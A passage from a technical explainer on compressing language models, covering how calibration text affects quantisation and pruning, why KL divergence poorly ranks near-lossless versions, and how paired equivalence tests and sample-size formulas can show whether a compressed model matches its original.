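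In 2023, Williams and Aletras tested the assumption that any sample text is suitable for compressing a model. They drew ten samples from each of five sources, including web pages, news and Wikipedia, and used them to compress nine models with four methods. When they quantised LLaMA-7B to 4 bits with GPTQ, its average accuracy on ten tasks was between 63.1 and 63.3 per cent for every source. When they pruned half its weights with SparseGPT in the 2:4 pattern, average accuracy ranged from 52.0 to 54.0 per cent. The largest gap between sources was 3.6 points, for a pruned Vicuna-7B.

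Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024), in *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, found the same difference between quantisation and pruning in newer models. They also tried calibrating with text each model had written itself and with tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. The table shows the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 67.8 per cent before compression.

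| Calibration text | AWQ, 4-bit | SparseGPT, 2:4 | Wanda, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (C4) | 66.9% | 54.8% | 49.0% |
| Wikipedia | 67.1% | 52.6% | 49.2% |
| Written by the model | 66.6% | 53.8% | 49.1% |
| Random tokens | 66.0% | 47.3% | 44.7% |

Calibrating on random tokens instead of web pages lowers the score by about one point with AWQ and by 7.5 points with SparseGPT. Rounding to 4 bits moves every weight only a little, whatever the calibration text. A pruning method relies on that text to decide which weights to delete, and SparseGPT also uses it to adjust the remaining weights.

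Calibrating on text generated by the model itself helped Phi-2 most. Microsoft had trained Phi-2 largely on text written by another model, so ordinary web text may represent its training data poorly. After pruning with SparseGPT, Phi-2 scored 56.4 per cent when calibrated on its own text and 54.3 per cent when calibrated on web pages.

### Text that covers several abilities

These averages come mainly from tests of common sense and language. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* that such averages can hide very large differences in other abilities. They removed 60 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's weights with SparseGPT, using 128 passages of calibration text in each run. The table gives the percentage of the original model's score that remained. The balanced mixture drew equally on four kinds of text, and the programming-heavy mixture used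 the same four kinds with more code.

| Calibration text | General language and facts | Common sense | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (C4) | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| Mathematics problems | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| Programming-heavy mixture | 58.1 | 84.0 | 59.8 | 21.8 |
| Balanced mixture | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

A developer who tested only common sense would see almost no difference between these models, although the one calibrated on web pages had lost nearly all its programming ability. The model calibrated on the balanced mixture had the best overall average but still lost nearly half of its programming score and more than 60 per cent of its mathematics score.

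The balanced version also did better on tests that did not resemble the calibration text, keeping 64.4 per cent of the original's score, compared with 44.4 per cent for the version calibrated on web pages. The choice of calibration text mattered less in milder pruning. At 30 per cent sparsity, the balanced version kept 97.9 per cent of the score and the web-page version kept 93.3 per cent. With Wanda at 60 per cent sparsity, the two were less than 4 points apart.

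However, calibrating on a task does not always help with that task. Bandari, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?*, pruned older Llama models and found that arithmetic problems generally worked as well as web text or better as calibration data, while text from a particular test did not reliably give the best score on that test. They also report that questions with answers worked much better than questions alone. But each question-only passage held one question and the rest was padding, so it also contained far less text for calibration.

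Studies disagree about whether calibrating on specialised text helps 4-bit quantisation. He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, replaced Wikipedia text with mathematics questions, and the mathematics scores of 4-bit Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B rose by 5 to 7 points. Programming questions raised their programming scores by 4 to 9 points. von Rad and colleagues used mathematics and science problems and found no significant improvement in quantised models. They did find a large improvement in pruned models, where Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 36.9 to 55 per cent.

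The favourable result for quantisation is less convincing because the scores vary so much. Calibrated on the same Wikipedia text, Qwen2.5-7B scored 34 per cent on programming after GPTQ and 62 per cent after AWQ. The GPTQ score was 58 per cent with 16 calibration passages and 34 per cent with 128. Differences this large are unusual at 4 bits, and in *UNICOMP* the same two methods gave Qwen2.5-7B almost identical mathematics scores. Something other than the subject of the calibration text may therefore have affected the results.

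Below 4 bits, the calibration text clearly matters for quantisation too. Lian and colleagues more than doubled a 3-bit model's accuracy by calibrating it on worked mathematics problems. *Beyond 4 bits* reports that calibrating a 2-bit Phi-4-mini on reasoning text instead of web text raised its score on written mathematics and programming from 12.2 to 37.4 per cent, but lowered its score on question answering from 63.3 to 58.5 per cent.

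Short retraining after 2-bit quantisation worked best when the retraining text differed from the calibration text, so developers have to choose the two together. Models calibrated on web text did better when retrained on mathematics, and those calibrated on mathematics did better when retrained on web text.

### Languages other than English

von Rad and colleagues conclude that compression does more harm in other languages than in English, as might be expected given that most calibration text is in English. They report that Llama 3.1 8B, quantised with GPTQ, kept 99.9 per cent of its original knowledge score but only 90.1 per cent of its multilingual score. But the two scores differ in more than language, because half of the multilingual score comes from BBQ, the English-language test of social bias, and the knowledge score includes several easier tests. Comparing MMLU with a smaller version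 of it in 14 languages gives a different result.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU in English | MMLU in 14 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4% | 56.0% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 61.2% | 54.2% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 61.4% | 49.3% |
| SparseGPT, half removed | 48.3% | 46.3% |
| Wanda, half removed | 40.6% | 40.7% |

Quantisation did more harm across the 14 languages than in English, especially with GPTQ, whereas both pruned models lost more points in English. The result also depends on the model, as Qwen2.5-7B lost less than 2 points across the languages with either 4-bit method. Languages with less text online did not consistently lose more.

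Multiple-choice tests may understate the damage compression does in languages other than English. When Wen and colleagues had a pruned Qwen model write its answers, it lost far more accuracy in Swahili than in English.

Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, tested whether calibrating on text in the target language helps when pruning. They removed half the weights of Llama 3 and Aya-23 models, calibrating on web text in seven languages. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B pruned with SparseGPT. The factual questions come without a passage and are scored by how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

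| Language | Perplexity: English text | Perplexity: own language | Facts: original | Facts: English text | Facts: own language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 34.4 | 17.2 | 8.9 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| German | 14.7 | 12.1 | 26.8 | 9.7 | 10.5 |
| Russian | 13.6 | 9.9 | 16.4 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| Spanish | 17.3 | 14.2 | 27.2 | 12.1 | 12.0 |

Calibration text in the right language halved the perplexity in Arabic and lowered it in every other language, but the pruned model still lost more than half of its score on facts. It also lost nearly half in English, where the calibration text already matched, so a language mismatch cannot explain most of the loss.

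On other tasks, such as reading comprehension and school science, calibration text in the target language gave the best score in 26 of 50 comparisons. With seven languages to choose from, chance would put the target language first only about seven times, so the result is stronger than Kurz and colleagues suggest when they present it as mixed. The advantage was much clearer for SparseGPT (18 of 25 comparisons) than for Wanda (8 of 25). Matching the language is therefore a sensible default, though it does not restore what pruning removed.

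The researchers analysed the pruned models' internal workings and suggest that pruning keeps strong language-specific features but damages subtler ones that all languages share and that may support knowledge and reasoning. Calibration text can show which weights a model needs to write fluent Arabic, but 128 random web passages will cover few of the facts stored in the model.

### Models trained with the rounding in place

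All these comparisons start from a fully trained 16-bit model. Some developers instead include the rounding in training, so the model learns to work with the rounded values it will have when deployed.

In quantisation-aware training, the software keeps a precise copy of each weight but makes predictions with the rounded value. Suppose a weight can be 0.1 or 0.2 and its precise copy is 0.16, so the model uses 0.2. If a lower value would improve its predictions, training reduces the copy in small steps, and the model switches to 0.1 once the copy falls below 0.15. The other weights adapt at the same time. The software calculates each step as if rounding had no effect, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same.

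GPTQ is designed to keep each layer's output close to the original's. Training with rounding doesn't require this, so the model can move away from the original if that improves its predictions. But *Beyond 4 bits* estimates that training all of Phi-4-mini's weights this way takes 53.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1.0 for rounding the finished model to 2 bits.

Training can make a format usable when it would otherwise fail. Ordinary 2-bit rounding left Phi-4-mini at chance level on question answering, but EfficientQAT, a method that continues training with the rounding in place, reached 57.3 per cent. Replacing groups of weights with entries from a shared list reached 63.3 per cent without any training. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, EfficientQAT did better, at 69.0 per cent compared with 66.0 for the shared list.

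*Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that even when rounding happened during training, the extra prediction error caused by quantisation shrank as models grew and rose with the number of training tokens. Kumar and colleagues had found the same pattern for rounding after training. The 2025 paper covered models of 74 to 595 million weights, trained with 4-bit weights and activations on up to 100 billion tokens.

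Kumar and colleagues describe a model trained with fewer bits as behaving like one with fewer weights:

effective weights = N × (1 − e^(−P/g)),

where g is again a fitted constant, with a different value from before. If g were 2, a model trained with 4-bit weights would perform like a 16-bit model with 86 per cent as many weights, and one trained with 2-bit weights like a model with 63 per cent as many. Rounding only the weights does not make training cheaper, because the multiplications still run at high precision. Developers who want to save computation in training have to round the activations as well.

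Jokar found that some of the large open models released with 4-bit weights in 2025 and 2026 were trained with the rounding in place. If the developer publishes only the rounded weights, there is no 16-bit original to compare them with. Converting the file to 16 bits does not recreate one, since a weight rounded to 0.2 stays 0.2. The more precise copy of the weights kept during training is not a true original either, because the model never made its predictions with those values. An earlier 16-bit version could serve as a reference, but any differences would include the effects of further training as well as those of rounding.

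Benchmarks still work on a model published only in 4-bit form, but flips and KL divergence cannot measure what the developer's rounding changed, because there is no uncompressed version to compare against. Both can still measure the effect of further compression by someone else, with the published 4-bit model as the baseline.

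## What would show that a compressed model is as good as the original?

The best evidence is a test in which both models answer the same questions. Evaluators decide beforehand how large a drop in performance would matter, and include enough questions to rule out a drop of that size. Measuring how far the compressed model's predictions are from the original's takes less work and reliably identifies badly damaged models. For mildly compressed models, though, this measure mostly reflects how many answers changed rather than whether they improved or worsened.

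### Does distance from the original track quality?

Publishers have released hundreds of GGUF versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model from Alibaba, and running a full set of benchmarks on each would be expensive. Many people therefore choose between versions by their KL divergence from the original, which software can calculate from any text. KL divergence might even seem a better measure than accuracy, because gains and losses can cancel out in an accuracy score.

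In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested this practice on 28 versions of that model and 41 versions of Devstral Small 2, a 24-billion-weight programming model from Mistral. The versions ranged from about 2 to 10 bits per weight. They measured each version's KL divergence on Wikipedia text and compared it with the version's average score on tests of skills such as programming, mathematics, tool use and instruction following. The table gives the rank correlations, where −1 would mean that a higher divergence always went with a lower score.

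| Versions compared | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Devstral Small 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| Far from the original | −0.80 | −0.94 |
| Close to the original | 0.00 | −0.24 |

Most people would choose between versions close to the original, but among the 17 Qwen and 16 Devstral versions in that group, neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. None of the 14 variants of the measurement that the researchers tried reliably ranked these versions. The variants included perplexity, longer passages and the share of tokens for which both models' top prediction was the same.

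The result is weaker than it looks. The researchers set the boundary of the "close" group at a divergence below which the correlation was not significant, so the lack of correlation partly follows from how they defined the group. When they instead kept only versions with at least 99 per cent of the original's score, they found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. But the scores of these versions differ so little that any measure would have little to predict, and some of the remaining differences are chance. With only 16 to 22 versions in a group, the study could also have missed a moderate correlation. It gives no reason to prefer a version with a divergence of 0.02 to one with 0.04, but it does not show that they are equally good.

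All four researchers belong to ByteShape, a company that publishes quantised models. The test included one of its Qwen versions, which had a divergence of 0.069, just outside the close group. ByteShape therefore has an interest in showing that a higher divergence need not mean lower quality.

Measuring divergence on each programming problem separately did little to predict which problems a version would solve. In five Qwen versions, divergence was typically only 8 to 22 per cent higher on the problems a version failed than on those it solved. When just one of two versions solved a problem, picking the one with the lower divergence was right 42 to 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. All five of these comparisons included ByteShape's version, so they are not independent.

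### Gains, losses and the score

Nikolić and colleagues explain the result by splitting flips into gains, where only the compressed model is right, and losses, where only the original is. Let V be the number of flips, f the share of them that are gains and N the number of questions. There are f × V gains and (1 − f) × V losses. Subtracting the losses from the gains leaves V × (2f − 1), so

new score = old score + V × (2f − 1) / N.

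Suppose that 80 answers flip in a test of 1,000 questions and that f, the share of flips from wrong to right, is 0.45. The compressed model gains 36 correct answers and loses 44, so its score falls by 0.8 percentage points. If f were 0.55, the same number of flips would raise the score by 0.8 points.

Among the versions close to the original, KL divergence had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of flips for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. Its correlations with the share of gains were −0.14 for Qwen and −0.41 for Devstral, neither of them significant. Across all versions, these correlations with the share of gains were stronger, at −0.70 and −0.86. Heavy compression changes a model a lot and mostly makes it worse, so divergence seems to predict quality when the comparison includes badly damaged models.

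Divergence cannot show whether compression made an answer better or worse, because its formula does not include the right answer. Suppose a question has two options, and the original model gives the right one a probability of 0.45 and the wrong one 0.55. If compression swaps these probabilities, the model now gets the question right. If the original had instead given the right option 0.55, the same swap would make the model get the question wrong. The divergence is 0.02 in both cases.

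On one test, higher divergence did go with worse results, even among the close Qwen versions. The test presented school mathematics problems as pictures, and the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The researchers suggest that small deviations can build up through a calculation, whereas many different programs can solve the same programming task. They did not test this explanation, and the pattern did not appear in the text version of the same problems.

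Kübler and colleagues found similar flip rates with different effects on accuracy when they tested variants of Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 questions. Storing weights and activations in FP8 flipped 8.7 per cent of answers without lowering accuracy. Keeping the original weights but running attention and its cache in FP8 flipped 9.0 per cent and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, far more than chance would explain. Rerunning the original model, or changing its software or hardware, flipped 1.3 to 2.8 per cent.

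### Do newer distance measures solve the problem?

Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, proposed two other measures in September 2026. If P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the original and compressed models give to token x, the total variation distance is

TV = ½ × Σ | P(x) − Q(x) |.

A distance of 0.25 means that a quarter of the probability would have to move to different tokens to turn one set of predictions into the other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model with the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2:

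JS = ½ × KL(P‖M) + ½ × KL(Q‖M).

Both measures have a fixed maximum, whereas KL divergence can become very large if the compressed model gives almost no probability to a single token. Like KL divergence, they don't show whether the compressed model is better or worse, because they don't take the right answer into account. In the two-option example, the total variation distance is 0.10 for both the gain and the loss.

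The researchers tested five models on four sets of questions at six levels of precision. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 per cent in the 4-bit format Q4_K and 32.1 per cent in the older Q4_0, but its total variation distance from the original was 0.055 in Q4_K and 0.221 in Q4_0. Despite this fourfold difference, similar shares of answers flipped, 2.5 per cent in Q4_K and 2.9 per cent in Q4_0. One reason may be that the distance covers the whole vocabulary at the first token after the question, while the score depends only on the listed options. The original also scored only 32.1 per cent, compared with 61.4 per cent in another study of the same model, so this version of the test captured little of the model's ability.

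Distance is more useful when a test cannot detect any change. Two small models in the study answered "true" to every question in one set at every level of precision, so their accuracy never changed and no answer flipped. Distance would still measure a change in their probabilities, but not whether their answers were better or worse. Qamar and colleagues say their measures do not establish correctness.

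### A distance small enough to rely on

If the total variation distance between the two models' next-token distributions is small enough, it doesn't matter whether the compressed model changed for better or worse. This distance is the most that the probability of any token, or group of tokens, can change. At a distance of 0.01, compression can make a model that samples a one-token answer at most one percentage point less likely to get it right.

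*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* sets a standard using the expected acceptance rate, which is the average overlap between the original and compressed models' token probabilities. This equals 1 minus the total variation distance, apart from a small correction for rare tokens. At a rate of 0.99, the two models would pick the same token 99 per cent of the time if their random sampling were coordinated to make them agree as often as possible. The paper calls a compressed model distribution-lossless if it reaches about that rate, and task-lossless if it keeps at least 99 per cent of the original's benchmark score.

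The researchers looked for the fewest bits that met each standard, giving more bits to the layers that needed them. The table shows the bits per weight and, in brackets, the share of the benchmark score that remained.

| Model | Task-lossless | Distribution-lossless |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.72 (100.3%) | 5.70 (99.3%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.59 (99.6%) | 4.98 (100.3%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.30 (99.1%) | 5.19 (99.7%) |
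| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.59 (99.1%) | 6.55 (99.9%) |

Matching the original's predictions took about one to three more bits per weight than matching its scores. The extra bits had one measurable benefit in Qwen3-8B. On GSM8K, the version that matched the original's scores (task-lossless) wrote 2.2 per cent more reasoning than the original, while the version that matched its predictions (distribution-lossless) wrote no more.

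Even with an acceptance rate of 0.99, a 100-token answer would match the original model's in full only 37 per cent of the time, assuming each token has a 0.99 probability of matching. The differences may be harmless. When the researchers gave both versions of Qwen3-8B the same text up to each point, the compressed model's first choice of token differed from the original's 1.9 per cent of the time. The researchers describe these differences as minor matters of style, such as synonyms and punctuation, but the check covered only 15 prompts.

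The paper also reports that, for models close to the original, benchmark accuracy falls roughly in proportion to KL divergence, which seems to contradict Nikolić and colleagues. But one of the paper's experiments added increasing amounts of random noise to a model's weights, so little changed except the amount of damage. Nikolić and colleagues compared versions from several publishers, who had used different methods and calibration text. Accuracy can fall as divergence grows under one kind of damage, even if divergence cannot rank models damaged in different ways. In the table, for example, the Qwen3-8B version closer to the original scored slightly lower than the other, probably by chance.

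### Why finding no difference is not enough

If distance cannot show whether the compressed model is as good as the original, both models have to be tested on the same questions. Kübler and colleagues recommend counting only the flips, the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, because the other questions do not show which model is better. If compression did no harm, a flip would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The earlier example had 44 losses and 36 gains. With equal chances, 80 flips would include at least 44 losses about 22 per cent of the time, so this result is no evidence of damage.

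A test that finds no difference between a compressed model and the original does not show that they are equally good. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a guide written for psychologists, warns that a test may find no difference because its sample is too small. A developer could therefore make a damaged model appear as good as the original by testing it on very few questions.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest difference between the two models that would not matter, and then has to show that the true difference lies within it. This takes two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss larger than the margin and the other to rule out a gain that large. In practice, the developer checks that the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The method comes from drug research, where companies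 have to show that a cheaper version of a medicine works as well as the existing one.

For two models that answer the same N questions, the interval is approximately

d ± 1.645 × √( (p − d²) / N ),

where d is the difference in accuracy and p the share of answers that flipped. In the example, d is −0.008, p is 0.08 and N is 1,000, so the interval runs from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 0.7. With a margin of 2 points, the model fails the equivalence test, although the other test found no sign of damage. The right conclusion is that 1,000 questions were too few to tell.

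With the same rates on 8,000 questions, there would be 352 losses and 288 gains, and the interval would run from a loss of 1.3 points to a loss of 0.3. The compressed model would then be measurably worse than the original but also equivalent to it within 2 points. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* notes that tests for a difference and tests for equivalence can give any combination of results, because they test different hypotheses.

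### How many questions does a test need?

The number of questions needed depends on the margin and the flip rate, p. Each question contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the difference between the models. If the models are equally accurate, gains and losses are equally likely, so each contribution has variance p, and the typical error in the average difference over n questions is √(p/n).

To rule out a loss larger than the margin m, the measured difference has to be at least 1.645 typical errors above −m. Chance will put it no more than 0.842 typical errors below zero in 80 per cent of tests. The margin therefore has to cover both distances, which gives

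n = p × (1.645 + 0.842)² / m².

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives a required sample size of 1,855 for a typical comparison, with a flip rate of 12 per cent and a margin of 2 percentage points.

Singh says a full equivalence test needs 1,855 questions for an 80 per cent chance of success, but that is too few. A full test also has to rule out a gain larger than the margin, and with that many questions two equally good models would pass both parts only about 60 per cent of the time. The formula in Lakens uses 1.282 instead of 0.842 and gives about 2,570 questions. 1,855 questions are enough for a developer who only wants to show that the compressed model is not more than 2 points worse, which is often the real concern.

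The table applies both formulas to the typical flip rates that Singh found on three benchmarks and across all comparisons.

| Benchmark | Typical flip rate | Questions to rule out a 2-point loss | Questions to rule out a 2-point difference either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |

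GPQA, the science test, needs fewer questions than MMLU, even though it is harder, because fewer of its answers flip. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. That is enough to rule out a 2-point loss at its typical flip rate, but not enough to pass the full equivalence test reliably.

Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number of questions needed in every case. The number also quadruples if the compressed model is truly 1 point worse and the developer wants to rule out a loss of 2 points, because only half of the margin is left to allow for chance. A typical comparison needs 1,855 questions if the developer compares the two runs question by question, but 7,722 if the developer treats them as unrelated samples.

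Leaving out questions that rarely flip can reduce the computation needed for testing. Kübler and colleagues ran the original Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with some randomness in its answers. It answered 5,604 questions correctly every time or incorrectly every time. After these were dropped, the remaining questions included 86 per cent of the flips that 4-bit quantisation caused. They are not a representative sample of the full test, so the margin has to be converted back to the full test.

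### What do published comparisons show?

Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a quantised model and its original, each on one benchmark or part of one. Most come from a public leaderboard of 2023-era models that volunteers had quantised. The other 309 are Red Hat's tests of its own quantised versions of Llama 3.1, which range from 8 to 405 billion weights.

| | Older leaderboard models | Red Hat's Llama 3.1 versions |
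|---|---|---|
| Median share of answers that flipped | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median change in accuracy, up or down | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significantly different | 26.5% | 6.1% |

In both groups, the median flip rate was about five times the median change in accuracy. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but 128 of these still had flips. The newer models changed much less than the older ones, but in more than two-thirds of the comparisons in each group the test could show neither equivalence nor a difference.

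The fivefold ratio depends on the length of the test as well as on quantisation. More than three-quarters of the comparisons cover a single MMLU subject, with about 250 questions on average. If 12 per cent of answers flip on such a test, and each flip is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.5 points, an eighth of the flip rate. On all 14,042 MMLU questions, the typical change would be 0.2 points, a sixtieth of the flip rate. A large ratio can therefore mean that compression did no harm on average and that the test was long enough to show it.

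Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent or nearly equivalent to its original. They include claims from the papers that introduced GPTQ, AWQ, SparseGPT and Wanda, and from several of Red Hat's model descriptions. None came with a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equivalent. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six quoted a result measured afterwards. None came with question-by-question results for the tasks in the claim, although three had them for other tasks.

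The audit found poor reporting more often than tests that were too small. Eleven claims gave enough information to judge whether their tests were large enough for a margin of 2 points, and ten were. The exception was the GPTQ paper, which used 1,838 questions when Singh's formula requires 2,010. That requirement is uncertain because no source reported the flip rate for this comparison, so Singh estimated it from similar ones. At a lower but still plausible flip rate, Singh's formula would require only 1,364 questions, but the formula in Lakens would require about 1,890. A shortfall like this does not mean that the claim is false.

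### Which method wins can depend on the sample

People choosing how to compress a model often compare two methods. Singh tested how stable such comparisons are by quantising four Qwen and Llama models (1.5 to 8 billion weights) to 4 bits with both GPTQ and AWQ. Each method ran five times, each time with a new random sample of 128 passages from the same collection of web pages. In each run, both methods used the same sample.

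Changing the sample changed which of GPTQ and AWQ scored higher in five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. On GSM8K, for example, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 74.3 per cent with GPTQ and 73.7 per cent with AWQ, but GPTQ was 2.2 points ahead with one sample and 2.3 points behind with another. About 18 per cent of questions were answered correctly with only one of the two methods.

Three of the five reversals were on GSM8K, where Singh used only 1,000 questions. With so many flips, the measured difference between the methods has a typical error of about 1.3 points, so the choice of questions may explain some of those reversals. The two reversals on MMLU are more convincing because that test has 14,042 questions. Llama 3.1 8B did better with AWQ in four runs, by up to 4.7 points, and better with GPTQ in the fifth, by 1.8 points.

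This is compatible with earlier evidence that the choice of ordinary calibration text matters little in 4-bit quantisation. When two methods are nearly equal, an effect too small to matter for either alone can still decide which ranks first. Some effects were larger. The MMLU score of Llama-3.2-3B with GPTQ, for example, varied by 6.4 points between samples, which is unusual at 4 bits and may reflect something particular to Singh's set-up. Averaging over the five samples made the ranking much more stable in most cases.

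The scoring method can affect measured accuracy more than compression does. Changing the rule that extracts the final answer from the generated text raised one unquantised model's GSM8K accuracy from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent, even though the text was the same. A comparison is fair only if it scores both models in the same way.

### Five rules for reporting a comparison

Singh proposes that anyone who claims a compressed model is equivalent to its original should do five things:

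1. State the margin before running the test.
2. Run a paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report the flip rate next to the change in accuracy.
4. Give the number of questions used and the number required.
5. Release the result for every question.

The last rule is the easiest to follow and probably the most useful. The results for a few thousand questions take up only a few megabytes, and outsiders cannot check the claim without them. Anyone who has them can count gains and losses or repeat the test with a different margin.

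The rules apply directly only to answers that are either right or wrong. Graded texts, such as summaries and stories, need a different calculation, which Singh describes but did not test. The evidence behind the rules is also limited. The published comparisons are not a random sample of quantised models, 16 claims cannot represent the field, and the experiment covered only small models, two methods and two benchmarks. Singh, the sole author, used separate sessions of a language model to extract the details of the claims, and resolved disagreements between the sessions without a second person checking.

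Passing the test also shows only that the average score is close to the original model's. Suppose a test has 2,000 questions, of which 200 are in Swahili, and compression lowers accuracy on those by 15 points. If the other scores stay the same, the overall score falls by 1.5 points, which is inside a 2-point margin. A developer who cares about Swahili therefore has to test it separately, with enough questions for a reliable result. The same applies to written answers and long inputs. Checking whether the model's confidence still matches its accuracy requires a separate measure, such as the ECE.

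### Does a compressed model have to be faithful?

One could object that a compressed model only has to be good and need not resemble the original. A version that differs more from the original may even be better. Kübler and colleagues add that a model with a small, measurable loss can still be worth using if it is much faster or cheaper.

This argument is strong when the task has right answers and the test resembles the real use. Someone choosing a model to solve programming problems should compare how many problems each version solves. Also requiring the compressed model to match the original's predictions could require several more bits per weight and bring no benefit the user would notice, and it would preserve the original's mistakes.

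Faithfulness matters when people rely on what they know about the original. A developer may have tested the original for bias or safety, tuned prompts to it, or set a confidence threshold for passing questions to a person. An equal score on a general benchmark does not show that the test results, prompts or threshold still hold for the compressed model. The developer can repeat the tests on the compressed model or keep it close enough to the original that large changes are unlikely. Individual answers can also matter, because a customer will notice if a request that used to work stops working, even when gains and losses nearly cancel overall, as they did in the Cloudflare model.

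The distance between the two models' outputs is also a useful warning in tasks with no right answers to count, such as fiction or conversation. It can show that the compressed model writes differently, but people or a reliable automatic judge still have to decide whether it writes worse.

A compressed model can get almost the same benchmark score as the original and still behave differently. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* tested a version of Llama-3.3-70B compressed with QTIP, a 4-bit method that rounds weights jointly. The compressed model kept 99.9 per cent of the original's benchmark score, but its acceptance rate was only 0.954. It is good enough for someone who needs the same score on similar tasks, but not for someone who needs the same behaviour without testing it again.
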